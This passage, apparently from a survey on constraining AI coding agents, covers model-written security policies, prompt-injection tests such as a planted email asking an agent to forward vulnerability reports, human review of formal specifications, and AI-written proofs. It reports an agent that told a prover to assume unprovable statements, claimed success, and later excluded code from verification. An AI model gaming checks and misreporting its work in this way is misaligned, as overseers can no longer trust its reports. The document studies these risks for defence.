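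Wrong policies can be hard to notice. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) describes a rule about "the assigned nurse" that became a rule about any nurse. When a model wrote policies directly from prose, it omitted the ownership condition from 60% of the policies that needed one, and the condition on a record's status from 44% of the policies that needed one. These policies compile without errors, and because they permit too much, legitimate users are not refused access and have no problem to report.

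Mondl, Maisel and Brock, of the company Sondera, translated the medical policy from the Carnegie Mellon study into Cedar, a policy language from Amazon, in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026). One model wrote the rules, Cedar's own tools checked them for errors and contradictions, and a second model compared them with the original prose policy. The translation covered more than the 23 of the policy's 88 rules that Hong and colleagues had implemented by hand.

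Mondl and colleagues then replayed recorded runs of ordinary medical tasks through their policy, which blocked 94% to 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to change anything. They present this as evidence of broader coverage, but a policy that refused every change would have blocked all of these runs. The agents may well have broken rules, such as the one requiring confirmation before each change. But a replayed agent cannot correct itself after a refusal, and the researchers did not measure whether agents could still do their work under the policy.

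Some newer systems give the model a smaller role. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), the model fills in a fixed form for each sentence, and ordinary code compiles the forms into a policy. A model then translates each rule back into English and compares it with the original sentence, and a person reviews the rules that look wrong. *VIGIL* (2026) instructs its translator to output "Unsupported" instead of guessing when it cannot tie a rule to known actions, so the gap is visible.

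*AutoCedar* (2026) makes translations checkable by starting from a formal description of each policy. Ordinary code compiles the description into a correct Cedar policy, and a model rewrites the same description as prose, which produced 200 cases with known answers. This prose is probably more complete than what a hurried developer would write, so success on it may overstate how well a translator handles real instruction files.

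Adding a proof does not remove the problem. In Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, a model writes both a piece of policy code *p* and the conditions it should meet. A verifier then tries to prove

> {*C*pre} *p* {*C*post}

which means that if *C*pre holds before the code runs, *C*post holds afterwards. The proof rules out a mismatch between the code and its conditions, but the model may have misread the request in the same way when it wrote each of them. The system can ask the user to resolve ambiguities, and when no user is available it picks the most plausible reading. At runtime, another model extracts the policy's inputs from the agent's data. If that model wrongly reports that a file holds no secrets, the verified code will reach the wrong decision.

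### Policies written for a single task

The password reset needs an email library, but fixing a spelling mistake on the login page needs no new package. A permanent policy must allow package installation for both tasks or neither. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) notes that companies usually give people permissions by job role because nobody could adjust them for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can calculate the permissions for each task when it assigns the work.

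*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) introduced Conseca, a Google system that uses a language model to write an agent's security policy. This model receives the user's request, the tools' documentation, and other information that developers have marked as trusted, such as file names. For each kind of tool call, the policy specifies whether the agent may make it, what arguments the agent may pass, and the reason in English. Ordinary code then enforces the policy. Because the policy-writing model never receives incoming emails or web pages, instructions that an attacker hides there cannot change the rules.

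Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 file and email tasks. They also planted an email asking the reader to forward messages about security vulnerabilities.

| Policy | Average tasks completed | Blocked inappropriate actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 of 20 | No |
| Fixed, forbids only deletion | 12.2 of 20 | No |
| Fixed, forbids every change | 0 of 20 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 of 20 | Yes |

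Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one that told the agent to carry out the requests in urgent emails. The tasks were artificial and the attack was a single email, so this test demonstrates the idea more than it measures Conseca's security.

Google's later system can also restrict the order of actions and the data they use. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "refund the person who sent me money last week". The policy for this request requires the agent to read the list of transactions first, then allows it to send money only to a person and in an amount listed there.

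To test Sapien, the researchers assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checked whether the policy left any way to carry out each attack. This is a demanding test because it doesn't rely on the agent resisting anything. The policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on one benchmark but only 62–85% on another with longer tasks. Agents completed nearly as many tasks with the policies as without them.

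Coding makes it harder to decide what the policy writer may read. The request "add password reset" does not identify the folders with the login code or the command that runs the tests. The policy writer could look these up in the repository, but the repository also contains text from strangers. A policy writer that cannot read that text lacks the project context that most of the checkable rules in Zheng and colleagues' collection need, so its policy will probably be loose. Tiffany and colleagues accept that a vague request produces a loose policy that might permit harmful calls.

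Zheng and colleagues instead have the agent read the repository and write its own detailed rules, which can only add to the restrictions loaded before it started. An attacker who controls the agent can stop it from writing useful rules, but the earlier restrictions still apply. The agent's rules therefore help a cooperative agent avoid mistakes, but any guarantee has to come from the restrictions it cannot change.

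### Does a model-written policy only move the trust?

It seems odd to trust a language model to write the policy if nobody trusts one to act. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls it circular for the model that needs permission to also write the policy, since a manipulated prompt could then be used to gain more authority through the authorization process itself. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Conseca for assuming that its policy writer is safe. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that a language model has no exact contract that anyone could prove it meets, so using one to write the policy makes the trusted computing base probabilistic.

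Tiffany and colleagues reply that writing the policy is much safer than carrying out the task. The policy writer reads no untrusted text, so it is less exposed to prompt injection, and its task is short and well defined, so it has few steps in which to drift from its goal. This answers the worry about manipulation fairly well. But the policy writer could still misunderstand the request, and the argument assumes that the model follows its instructions. A company worried that its agent is misaligned would gain little by having the same model write the policy.

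A stronger reply is to check the policy without a model. In *ActGov* (2026), the model only proposes rules. A solver, a program that searches for cases satisfying a set of logical conditions, then looks for a case where the proposed policy would break an invariant people set beforehand. The system deploys the policy only if no such case exists. For those invariants, nobody has to trust the model, because a bad proposal fails the check. Someone still has to write the invariants, but a rule such as "no task may push to the main branch" is the same for every task. Anything the invariants don't cover still depends on the model's translation.

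Writing the policy down is useful even without such a check. *ToolGuardian* (2026) warns that a wrong rule, enforced deterministically, gives the same wrong answer every time. But people can test a fixed policy, find the rule behind a decision and correct it, which is much harder when a model judges each action afresh. Enforcement can then bound the agent relative to *P*, while tests and review provide the evidence that *P* matches *N*.

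The remaining option is to ask the user. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests showing people a readable version of the permissions to approve or narrow, or using pre-approved templates for common tasks. Reviewing permissions takes attention, and templates are less flexible. Developers who use Conseca can also ask for approval, with a reason in English beside each rule, but the reason may not match the rule. In one of Tsai and Bagdasarian's examples, the reason is that an email's sender must be `alice`, but the rule accepts any sender whose name contains `alice`, including `malice`.

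## Whether people can understand and check a formal policy

Asking a person to approve a policy only helps if that person can recognize a bad one. This takes three abilities:

- *Reading* is knowing what a single rule permits or forbids.
- *Predicting* is working out what a whole set of rules will decide about a given action.
- *Judging* is telling whether those decisions are the ones the owner wants.

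A person can read every rule correctly and still predict wrongly. Suppose a model translates clauses 5 and 6 of the password-reset specification, which limit the agent's connections and its pushes, into two rules:

```
Rule 1: permit any network action if the host is the
        package registry or the company's repository
Rule 2: permit a push if the branch name begins with agent/
```

As in Cedar, the monitor refuses everything by default and allows an action if at least one rule permits it and no rule forbids it. Rule 2 doesn't mention a host, so it permits a push even to a stranger's server, as long as the branch has the right kind of name. Both rules are easy to read, but a reviewer who remembers the original clauses would expect pushes to go only to the company's repository. Those clauses were restrictions that an action had to satisfy together, while the rules are permissions, and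 either one is enough to allow a push.

Judging whether a policy should allow an action takes knowledge that isn't in the policy. Suppose someone repairs rule 2, and a reviewer correctly predicts that the policy now lets the agent push a branch called `agent/reset` to the company's repository. If the company's build server runs the code on every new branch, with access to the customer database, the company may not want to allow the push. A reviewer who has never worked with the build server has no reason to object.

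### How well people predict what a specification allows

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well 62 adults could make predictions from rules written in *signal temporal logic*, a language for requirements about how quantities change over time. For example, G[0,20](*d* > 1) means that the distance *d* stays above 1 from time 0 to time 20.

After a short introduction with practice questions, each participant judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. A case gave the starting positions and a specification for the blue team's plans. To win, blue had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red players, who never moved. Participants chose one of three answers:

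- The specification is valid, because every plan that meets it wins.
- It is invalid, because some plan that meets it loses.
- It is invalid, because no plan can meet it.

A security policy can fail in the last way too. Suppose the company requires the agent to run the tests before it pushes and forbids network sends after the agent reads a secret. Each rule is sensible, but the tests load the mail key, which is a secret, and a push is a network send, so together the rules forbid every push.

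On average, participants got 45% of the cases right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants usually recognized valid specifications, but they were wrong more often than right about those that allowed blue to lose. This is the dangerous kind of mistake for a security policy, because the reviewer approves rules that allow an attack.

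Participants were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat better (a weak correlation of 0.28) but were especially prone to overconfidence. Presenting some of the specifications as indented English or decision trees instead of formulas made no statistically significant difference.

The 45% does not measure how often a security engineer would misread an access policy. Only 13 of the participants counted as familiar with formal methods, and reasoning about every possible path across a grid is probably harder than reading a list of permitted hosts. The experiment also gave participants the goal of winning the game, so it did not test whether people notice when a specification leaves out something they want.

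An earlier study that Siu and colleagues review suggests that training helps with reading more than with prediction. Students in a course on formal specification recognized the symbols of the Z language 89% of the time but interpreted incomplete operations correctly only 63% of the time. Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers that described temporal logic specifications as human-interpretable. None had tested the claim on anyone other than its own authors.

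### How well programmers recognize a wrong statement

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment with 86 programmers in Python, a language they already knew. An *assertion* is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false, so it works as a small formal specification.

Each programmer judged ten assertions that language models had written about the results of short functions. Half of the assertions were wrong. The programmers saw the function, its documentation and the assertion, and had to say whether the assertion was correct, assuming that the function itself was correct.

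Such mistakes can be subtle. In one example from the paper, a function reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The model's assertion requires that whenever the function returns true, some pair of *unequal* numbers is that close. For the list 2, 2 the function correctly returns true, but the assertion fails because the two numbers are equal. The assertion also checks nothing when the function returns false.

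Like the participants in the temporal logic experiment, the programmers tended to accept what they were shown. They judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is about chance. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

Explanations in English did not help overall. Programmers were less accurate with poor explanations than with exact ones, but poor explanations raised their confidence from 3.99 out of 5 with no explanation to 4.25. Conseca's English reasons for its rules could have the same effect when those reasons are wrong.

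These functions were short exercises unrelated to security, and each assertion stood alone, so the experiment shows little about how people predict the combined effect of many rules. Participants also had documentation describing what each function should do. Security policies often come without such a description, which makes them harder to judge. But a rule such as "connect only to these two hosts" is simpler than most assertions about lists, and people may do better with systems they know well.

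Some evidence suggests that a better presentation would help. In *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026) translated model-written Python programs into structured English, using mostly fixed rules to keep the English close to the code. Two experienced programmers then examined about 200 bugs from each of two models. They judged that someone could recognize more than 80% of the bugs from the English alone, usually by reading one line and a few lines around it.

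But the two programmers had the failing tests and error messages in front of them, so this result shows that people can see the bugs when they know where to look. The researchers' tool helps users find bugs by highlighting suspicious lines and asking a specific question about each. Depending on the setting, 28.7% to 73.2% of programs passed their tests without this kind of review, and 65.4% to 93.5% passed with it. The same approach could work for policies, although the researchers tested it only on code.

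### Permission prompts

A person answering a permission prompt approves or denies one action at a time, so they don't have to predict what a set of rules will do. They still have to predict what the action will do, which for `npm test` depends on a script that the agent may have changed.

Many developers skip these decisions by letting the agent act without asking, as OWASP observed. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026) describes the tradeoff Microsoft faced with its Azure SRE Agent. Human review made the agent safer but limited its autonomy, while permanent credentials preserved its autonomy but increased the risk. Microsoft put the controls in the software around the model. In *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, part of NVIDIA's research on a sandbox called OpenShell, Watson (2026) also argues that permission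 review breaks down at the scale at which agents work. Both companies offer products that reduce the need for review, so their views are weaker evidence than an experiment on developers would be.

The assertion study indirectly indicates how much attention careful review takes. In Kaufman and colleagues' pilot, participants began to lose attention after ten items, so the researchers limited each session to ten, which took 45 to 60 minutes. Suppose the agent makes 200 tool calls while building the password reset and asks for permission 40 times. A developer reviewing the requests at that pace would need three to four hours and would probably be inattentive by the end.

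Most approval requests are harmless, so a developer who approves them without reading usually suffers no consequences and has little reason to stop. Requests are more useful when they are rare and concern something the developer can recognize, such as a push to the main branch.

### Checking a few invariants instead of every rule

People may not need to understand the detailed policy. If they can agree on a few invariants, a machine can prove that the policy implies them, and only the invariants have to be simple enough for a person to check.

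Tether, which enforces rules about the effects of an agent's commands, was designed to have policies that people can understand and check, but its benchmark policy has 24 rules and many lists of files and hosts. The rule for writing to system files alone combines eight conditions using "and", "or" and "not". The rule for copying over system files is similar, but it checks the copied file's label under one exemption and not under another. The difference may be deliberate, because a package installer has to copy files that came from the internet, but a reader couldn't tell that from the rule.

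Sistla and colleagues proved that the policy satisfies seven invariants. The last column below lists the definitions that a reader also has to check.

| Invariant | Meaning | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| No secret access | If the model's history starts without Secret data, none ever enters it | Which data has the label Secret |
| No tainted escalation | The agent cannot gain administrator rights after seeing Sensitive, Secret or Untrusted data | The labels on everything it can read |
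| System integrity | The agent cannot create, change or delete protected system files | The list of protected files and five lists that define exemptions |
| No tainted protected edits | After seeing Sensitive, Secret or Untrusted data, the agent can change no protected files except caches | The labels, the protected files and the caches |
| No exfiltration | Secret data stays on local hosts, and Sensitive data goes only to those hosts and the application's own services | The labels and two lists of hosts |
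| Host blocklist | No data goes to a blocked host | The list of blocked hosts |
| Host allowlist | The agent uses only local hosts, the application's services and hosts declared for the task | Three lists of hosts |

The main part of the first proof is short enough to follow by hand. It shows that *T*, the label on the model's history, never reaches Secret:

1. At the start, *T* is at most Sensitive, by assumption.
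2. Only two kinds of action can raise *T*: reading data from the computer, and receiving data from the network.
3. One rule forbids reading anything labeled Secret, and another forbids receiving it. Any permitted action therefore combines *T* with a label that is at most Sensitive, and the result is at most Sensitive as well.
4. By induction, *T* stays at most Sensitive however many actions the agent takes.

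The other 22 rules can't invalidate this argument, because in this policy a single refusal blocks an action even if other rules permit it. The full proof also has to show that Secret data keeps its label when the agent copies it.

A language model wrote the proofs, but people do not have to trust the model, because a computer checked every step in Lean, a programming language for machine-checked proofs. The proofs hold for runs of any length and any starting labels. If an invariant is false, the model can look for a *counterexample*, here a sequence of permitted actions that breaks the invariant.

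This division of labor could save a lot of work. According to Sistla and colleagues, the security community took around five years to develop practical policies for SELinux, which controls what Linux programs may do. For Tether, a language model revised the detailed rules, and the researchers had each revision verified against the invariants. A person who understood the invariants would not have to reread all 24 rules after every change.

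### A solver query worked by hand

For simpler questions, a solver can often find the answer without anyone writing a proof. Consider the two rules for connections and pushes again, and suppose the company asks whether the agent can reach any host other than the registry and its own repository. Let *R* be the registry and *C* the company's repository. The solver looks for an action that makes both of these statements true:

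```
allowed:  (host = R or host = C)
          or (action = push and branch begins with "agent/")

bad:      host ≠ R and host ≠ C
```

The second statement contradicts the first line of "allowed", so the other line must be true. The action is therefore a push, and its branch name begins with `agent/`. Nothing in that line restricts the host, so any other host will do. The solver might return:

```
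action = push
host   = "git.example.net"
branch = "agent/a"
```

The company can repair rule 2 by adding the condition `host = C`. Both ways of satisfying "allowed" then contradict "bad", so the solver finds that no action is both allowed and bad. This proves the claim for every possible host and branch name, including ones nobody would think to test.

A counterexample also makes the reviewer's job easier, because they only have to judge whether one particular action is acceptable, rather than predict what the rules will decide about every action. Neither experiment gave participants counterexamples.

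Several companies now offer such checks. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) introduces a verifier for CEL, a language for writing short conditions. In one example, an agent simplifies a rule that allows network ports 80 and 443 only in production, but leaves out a pair of parentheses. The verifier finds that the new rule also allows port 443 outside production. In another, a policy has a sensible rule that admits a program if an administrator requests it or someone has approved it, but an earlier rule admits privileged programs into production without either condition. The verifier returns an example of a request that the earlier rule lets through.

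NVIDIA's OpenShell includes a prover that verifies which permissions a policy grants. According to Watson's (2026) notes on the code, the prover checks whether data can leave and whether the agent could still change something it was meant only to read. OpenShell is also adopting the policy language Cedar, partly because comparing Cedar policies is decidable, which means an algorithm can always determine whether one policy allows something that another does not (Raman, 2026, *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*). Amazon's cloud division has a service that uses automated reasoning to block agents' tool calls when the calls violate a company's policies (Pogorelec, 2026, *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*).

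Tools differ in which questions they can answer about a policy. Sistla and colleagues point out that the checks for Cedar and OpenShell consider one action at a time. These checks can prove that an agent never connects to a certain host, but they can't prove that it never sends data after reading a secret, because that depends on the order of actions. Tether can prove both properties.

### What short invariants leave out

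The seven invariants depend on definitions that are easy to get wrong. By default, the policy's list of blocked hosts is empty and its list of declared hosts matches every host, so the two invariants about these lists hold but rule nothing out until someone changes the settings. Sistla and colleagues declared the permitted hosts for each task in their evaluation, but a company that read only the names of the invariants might assume it was already protected.

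Labels cause similar problems. The default settings label `/etc/shadow`, the file where Linux stores hashed passwords, as Internal. The invariant against exfiltration protects only Sensitive and Secret data. So unless a company chose a stricter label or restricted the hosts, the policy would let an agent with access to the file upload it anywhere, and all seven invariants would still hold. The same could happen to the mail key in the password-reset example, because Tether treats the settings file as Public if no label rule matches it.

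The answer to a question as simple as "Can data leave?" also depends on how the question is defined. NVIDIA's prover requires information about what the policy permits, what each credential authorizes, and what each program in the sandbox can do. In April 2026, Watson changed the query about data leaving so that it skips destinations where the sandbox already enforces rules on individual requests. The query about writing now reports a problem only if the policy explicitly declares read-only access. These changes may well remove unhelpful warnings, but users have to know about them to understand what the prover has checked when it reports no problem.

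The solver can also have limits. Google's verifier returns "Inconclusive" when a possible problem depends on a custom function it can't model, and it checks deeply nested data only to a depth the user can set. An inconclusive result is safe if the company treats it as a refusal, but a company in a hurry may accept the policy anyway.

Better definitions and solvers would not help people find flaws they never check for. The repaired policy for connections and pushes still has another flaw from the original version. Rule 1 permits *any* network action on the company's repository, including a push to the main branch. The query about hosts could not reveal this because such a push goes to a permitted host. To find the flaw, someone has to ask separately whether the agent can push to a branch outside `agent/`.

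Yuan and colleagues found a similar problem in requests for code. Requests that left something out were the largest single source of the bugs visible in English, accounting for 44% to 47% of them.

A policy that refused every action would also satisfy all seven of Tether's invariants, so proofs of this kind would not reveal the conflict between running the tests and pushing a branch. To find that conflict, the company would have to check whether any permitted run completes the task, or try the policy on ordinary work, as Sistla and colleagues did.

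### Which premises survive

A proof connecting the policy to the invariants does not affect premise 1 of the argument from comprehensibility, which is that a bound is only as good as its policy. The company still depends on the invariants, labels and lists being right.

Premise 2 holds in a weaker form. Someone still has to be able to tell whether the policy matches what people mean, but they can check a short list of invariants and the definitions they use instead of every rule. The two experiments suggest that reading even short statements is not a reliable check, because people tend to accept wrong ones. Reviewers should also use a solver to find examples of actions the policy permits, especially ones they expect it to forbid.

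Premise 3, that checking the policy takes more understanding than anyone has, is false for many partial specifications, such as a list of permitted hosts. But checking that a policy is complete requires knowing that its invariants cover every important harm, and no proof about the policy can establish this. For example, nobody would write an invariant about the old mobile app's sign-in keys without knowing that the keys exist.

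## Specifying the security of the code the agent writes

A company could get every rule about hosts, branches and packages right and still publish a reset page whose links never expire. Clause 8 of the password-reset specification is about the finished application. It allows a token to change the password of only one account, only once, and only within an hour of the token's creation. To guarantee this before release, someone has to state the clause as a property of the program and prove that the program has it.

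### Contracts and proofs

Programmers usually specify a function with a *contract*. Its *precondition* must be true when the function starts, and its *postcondition* must be true when the function returns. The caller is responsible for the precondition, and whoever writes the function is responsible for the postcondition.

Several languages let a machine check that code meets its contract. Dafny has contracts built in, and Verus adds them to Rust, a widely used language for systems software. In both, the programmer writes preconditions after `requires` and postconditions after `ensures`. The verifier turns the code and its contract into logical statements called *proof obligations* and passes them to a solver. If the solver can't prove one, the programmer adds hints, such as a loop invariant. In Lean, a person or an AI writes the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks each step.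 Unlike a test, which checks a single input, either kind of proof covers every input that meets the precondition.

Preconditions need special care in security because the caller may be an attacker. A function that requires a live token is safe only if other code checks the token first. The verifier enforces this check in the code it examines, but an unverified part of the application can still pass the function any value.

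### A proved reset token that a stranger can guess

Here is a contract for clause 8. As before, a mark after a name refers to its value after the operation.

```
live(t, now):   t is in tokens, unused, and at most 60 minutes old

issue(a, now) returns t
    requires    a is an existing account
    ensures     t was not in tokens before
    ensures     tokens' = tokens plus t (unused, for a, created at now)
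    ensures     password' = password

reset(t, p, now)
    ensures     if live(t, now):
                    password' = password, except that t's account has p
                    tokens'   = tokens, except that t is used
                otherwise:
                    password' = password  and  tokens' = tokens
```

"One account" and "within an hour" follow directly from the contract for `reset`. "Once" takes a short argument:

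1. A successful reset marks *t* as used.
2. Neither function makes a used token unused again, because `reset` only marks tokens as used and `issue` only adds tokens that were not there before.
3. So *t* is never live again, and any later reset with *t* changes nothing.

This assumes that no other code changes the two tables. Now suppose the agent writes `issue` as follows:

```
issue(a, now):
    t = counter
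    counter = counter + 1
    store t as an unused token for a, created at now
    return t
```

The only difficult part of the proof is showing that *t* is new. This follows from the invariant that every stored token is smaller than `counter`, which holds when the table is empty and stays true after each call, so a verifier would accept this code.

The code is also badly insecure. A stranger can request a reset for their own account and receive a link with token 5001. They can then request a reset for a victim's account, guess that its token is 5002, and choose a new password for the victim without seeing the victim's email.

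The contract doesn't require tokens to be unpredictable, and no postcondition on the value of *t* could. A good random generator might also return 5002, so checking a single token can't show whether it was predictable. Like noninterference, unpredictability depends on what the program could have done in other runs. The contract can instead restrict where the value comes from, for example by requiring `issue` to take at least 128 bits from the operating system's random generator. The proof would then assume that the generator's output is unpredictable.

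This takes one line, but only an author who thinks of the attack will write it. The contract also doesn't restrict where the application sends the token, and it allows an old link to keep working after the customer has used a newer one.

### Why proofs have become cheap

The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of four expert person-years for a Dafny proof of the engine that checks permissions in Amazon's cloud. Effort on this scale kept formal verification out of ordinary software.

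According to *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, a post from the F* verification language project, agents have been able to write hundreds of thousands of lines of programs and proofs since late 2025. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) describes a collection of security software written almost entirely by agents in SPARK, a version of Ada designed for verification. The verifier proved all 49,280 proof obligations. For one encryption scheme, Philipp spent about six hours supervising the agent, while a junior developer took six weeks to do similar work by hand. Including review and preparation, Philipp estimates that using the agent reduced the human time needed by a factor of 20 to 40, but this is based on one comparison with one developer.

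Larger projects remain harder. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave agents 43 multi-file Lean projects with 2,705 human-reviewed specifications and asked them to write both the code and the proofs. The best agent completed 27 projects, and ten were not completed by any agent tested. The agents tended to work on each specification separately instead of building a shared set of lemmas.

Proof suits AI because the checker rejects a bad proof and the agent can try again. Failure to finish a proof can also reveal a bug in the code. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), an agent got stuck on a proof about a function that overwrote bytes it had just produced. It drafted a bug report and suggested a one-line fix.

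The checker has to be strict. An agent in Philipp's project told the prover to assume the statements it could not prove, then reported success. After Philipp forbade this, the agent excluded pieces of code from verification instead.

No checker does the same job for the specification. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), in which agents build verified checkers for untrusted software, calls specifications "the remaining risk". In an example from Philipp's collection, the agent wrote code for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, and put two ingredients of the encryption keys in the wrong order. Every proof succeeded because the obligations for that code covered only errors such as overflows. The mistake appeared when the program tried to exchange an encrypted message with OpenSSH, which was written independently.

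### Specifications written by models

If agents can write proofs, a company might let them write the specifications too. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways the result can fail. The last column shows how each applies to the reset token.

| Failure surface | Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| A: acceptance | Does the verifier accept the proof? | The verifier cannot show that `reset` marks the token as used |
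| B: binding | Does the function's postcondition refer to the specification? | `reset` has no postcondition, so there is little to prove |
| C: fidelity | Does the specification express what the user wanted? | The postcondition leaves out "once" |

The researchers reproduced an earlier system in which a model, here Claude Opus 4.7, solves programming exercises in Dafny. On one benchmark, the verifier accepted 99.1% of 1,640 attempts. Of those, 94.7% had no postcondition at all, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a definition in the specification. The model was following an example in its prompt that also had no postcondition, so this result mostly shows that a high acceptance rate can mean little. The check for surface B is also crude, because it rejects useful postconditions written directly into the code.

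The researchers' own system enforces that check. It produced fully verified programs in 1,080 of 2,080 attempts on one set of Rust exercises and in 1,545 of 6,870 on another, but 11.5% of the verified programs from the first set and 14.8% from the second still failed hidden tests. Some failures may come from the translation into Rust or from the tests, but a weak specification is a likely cause. In one of the paper's examples, a specification for finding the largest number in a list accepts any result that isn't negative, so a program can return 0 for the list 5, 3, 7.

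Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, compared generated contracts with reference contracts. They collected 13,716 Verus files from four systems and five models on 762 tasks, and analyzed 7,081 that the verifier had accepted. Each file went through three checks:

- whether the contract is trivial, with a precondition that is never true or a postcondition that is always true
- whether it accepts correct results and rejects wrong results and invalid inputs in a set of test cases
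- whether Verus can prove it equivalent to the reference

Only 42.3% of the accepted files passed all three, and 53.5% failed at least one. A failed equivalence proof doesn't show that a contract is wrong, since the solver may have failed to find a proof that exists. But about 45% of the failing files, or roughly a quarter of all the files the verifier accepted, had firmer evidence of an error, usually a specific case where the contract gave the wrong result. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, which are far behind the best current ones, so newer models may well do better.

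The references had flaws too. The researchers flagged 61 as suspicious and judged 36 of those probably defective. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of a Lean benchmark, reports similar mistakes. One specification for encrypting text by shifting letters had the direction reversed, so it described decryption. Another lacked a pair of parentheses, so a program that did nothing satisfied it.

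A harder test is whether a model writes the right specification when it is given wrong code. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave models the written requirement for a task and a C program, without revealing whether the program was correct. The 1,403 programs came from programming contests, and 903 were wrong. A faithful specification should make verification fail on a wrong program.

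Sometimes faulty code passed verification anyway, because the specification was either *weak* or *misled*. Suppose the agent's reset page accepts tokens for a day instead of an hour. A weak specification would leave out the time limit, and a misled one would copy the mistake and require "within a day". The faulty page would pass both. Asking the model to work out the expected behavior from the requirement alone, before it used the code, did not fully solve the problem. The weakness is not limited to old models, since the models included GPT-5.5. A company should therefore be wary of asking an agent to specify code it has just written.

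The VeriFast study found the opposite pattern. VeriFast is a verifier for programs with complicated memory structures. Fan and colleagues gave models 303 C functions, with the intended behavior described in English or in formal contracts, and asked them to write everything else VeriFast needs for a proof. The models preserved the intended behavior in more than 91% of cases, but only 31.4% of the functions passed verification. In a sample of 50 failures, 94% of the errors came from poor knowledge of this kind of verifier. The models were mostly preserving behavior that someone had already described, which is easier than working out what a user wants. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, and agents that can run the verifier repeatedly have since become much better at this kind of proof.

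### Estimating what a specification misses

Only the user knows what the user wants, so there is no independent answer against which to check a specification. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, treats this as the central obstacle and recommends using tests as a substitute. A specification should accept the correct result of each test and reject altered versions of that result. (Researchers call these two properties soundness and completeness, but they disagree about which is which.)

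For `reset`, a test might use a live token belonging to Ana. Afterward, Ana should have the new password, everyone else should have their old one, and the token should be used. Now alter this result in three ways:

1. Ana still has the old password.
2. Ben's password has changed as well.
3. The token is still unused.

A contract that leaves out "except that t is used" rejects the first two results but wrongly accepts the third. It scores two out of three, and the third result points to the missing requirement.

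Lahiri describes a specification for code that finds the elements two lists share. It required every element of the result to be in both lists, with no duplicates, and experts had rated it "strong". Testing the specification against altered results showed that it accepts an empty list for any input, because it never requires the shared elements to appear in the result.

Another method, like the tool that disabled parts of IronFleet, alters the code. It makes many small changes to a function and counts how often verification then fails. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading this score can be. In one example, a model wrote a faulty contract for a function that swaps upper and lower case. The postcondition required only that a lowercase letter become some capital letter, and the precondition excluded valid inputs such as `+`.

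| Contract | Share of 33 altered functions that fail verification |
|---|---|
| Empty | 0.09 |
| The model's contract | 0.36 |
| The same contract without the faulty precondition | 0.39 |
| Exact | 0.94 |

Fixing one of the two faults barely changes the score, and even an exact contract can't reach 1 because two of the altered functions behave like the original. Misu and colleagues therefore score the precondition and the postcondition separately for rejecting valid behavior and for accepting invalid behavior, so that an agent can tell which one to strengthen or relax. Among specifications that a verifier had accepted, most written by models and the rest by older tools, 22.7% had no postcondition, and only 35.6% both held on most valid runs and rejected most wrong results. Agents given the separate scores as feedback wrote adequate specifications for more tasks, including when judged on tests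 they had not seen.

To measure how much such tests miss, *VerusEval* (Wang et al.) made 943 small changes to contracts that were equivalent to their references. Of these, 415 weakened a postcondition, which is the dangerous kind of change for security because the contract then permits more results. The tests caught 334 of the 415, or about 80%. However, the experiment used reference contracts to help label the test cases, and a company with a new feature has none.

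These methods can find an omission only if altering a result exposes it. If a test replaces token 5001 with another unused number, the contract for `issue` should accept the change, because a random generator could also have returned that number. The contract could therefore get a perfect score while still permitting the counter.

### Asking the user about ambiguous cases

Lahiri uses the term *intent formalization* for the larger project of automatically translating what a user informally wants into specifications that a machine can check. These range from single tests, to conditions that a program checks as it runs, to contracts that a verifier proves, to specialized languages from which a tool generates the code. A company can choose how much to invest in specifying each part of its software. Generating code from specialized languages already works in narrow areas. One system Lahiri describes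 turned the English documents for 20 network formats into formal descriptions and generated provably correct parsers from them.

TiCoder is one of the less demanding methods. It generates several candidate programs, finds an input for which they give different results, and has the user choose the right one. For the password reset, the user might have to decide whether an old link should still work after the customer has used a newer one. Answering requires no knowledge of formal logic, and the question reveals one of the gaps in the contract for clause 8. In a study, 15 professional developers correctly judged 84% of the AI-written code when they used TiCoder, compared with 40% without it.

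TiCoder asks the user about a behavior only when the candidates disagree on it. If every candidate uses a counter for its tokens, or if every candidate fails to account for the old mobile app's separate sign-in keys, TiCoder does not raise the issue. Lahiri also notes that the evidence so far comes mainly from small, self-contained functions. It is less clear what to ask about software that shares data between many components, or how to combine the intent behind a change with everything the existing code must already do.

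### Bugs in software with proofs

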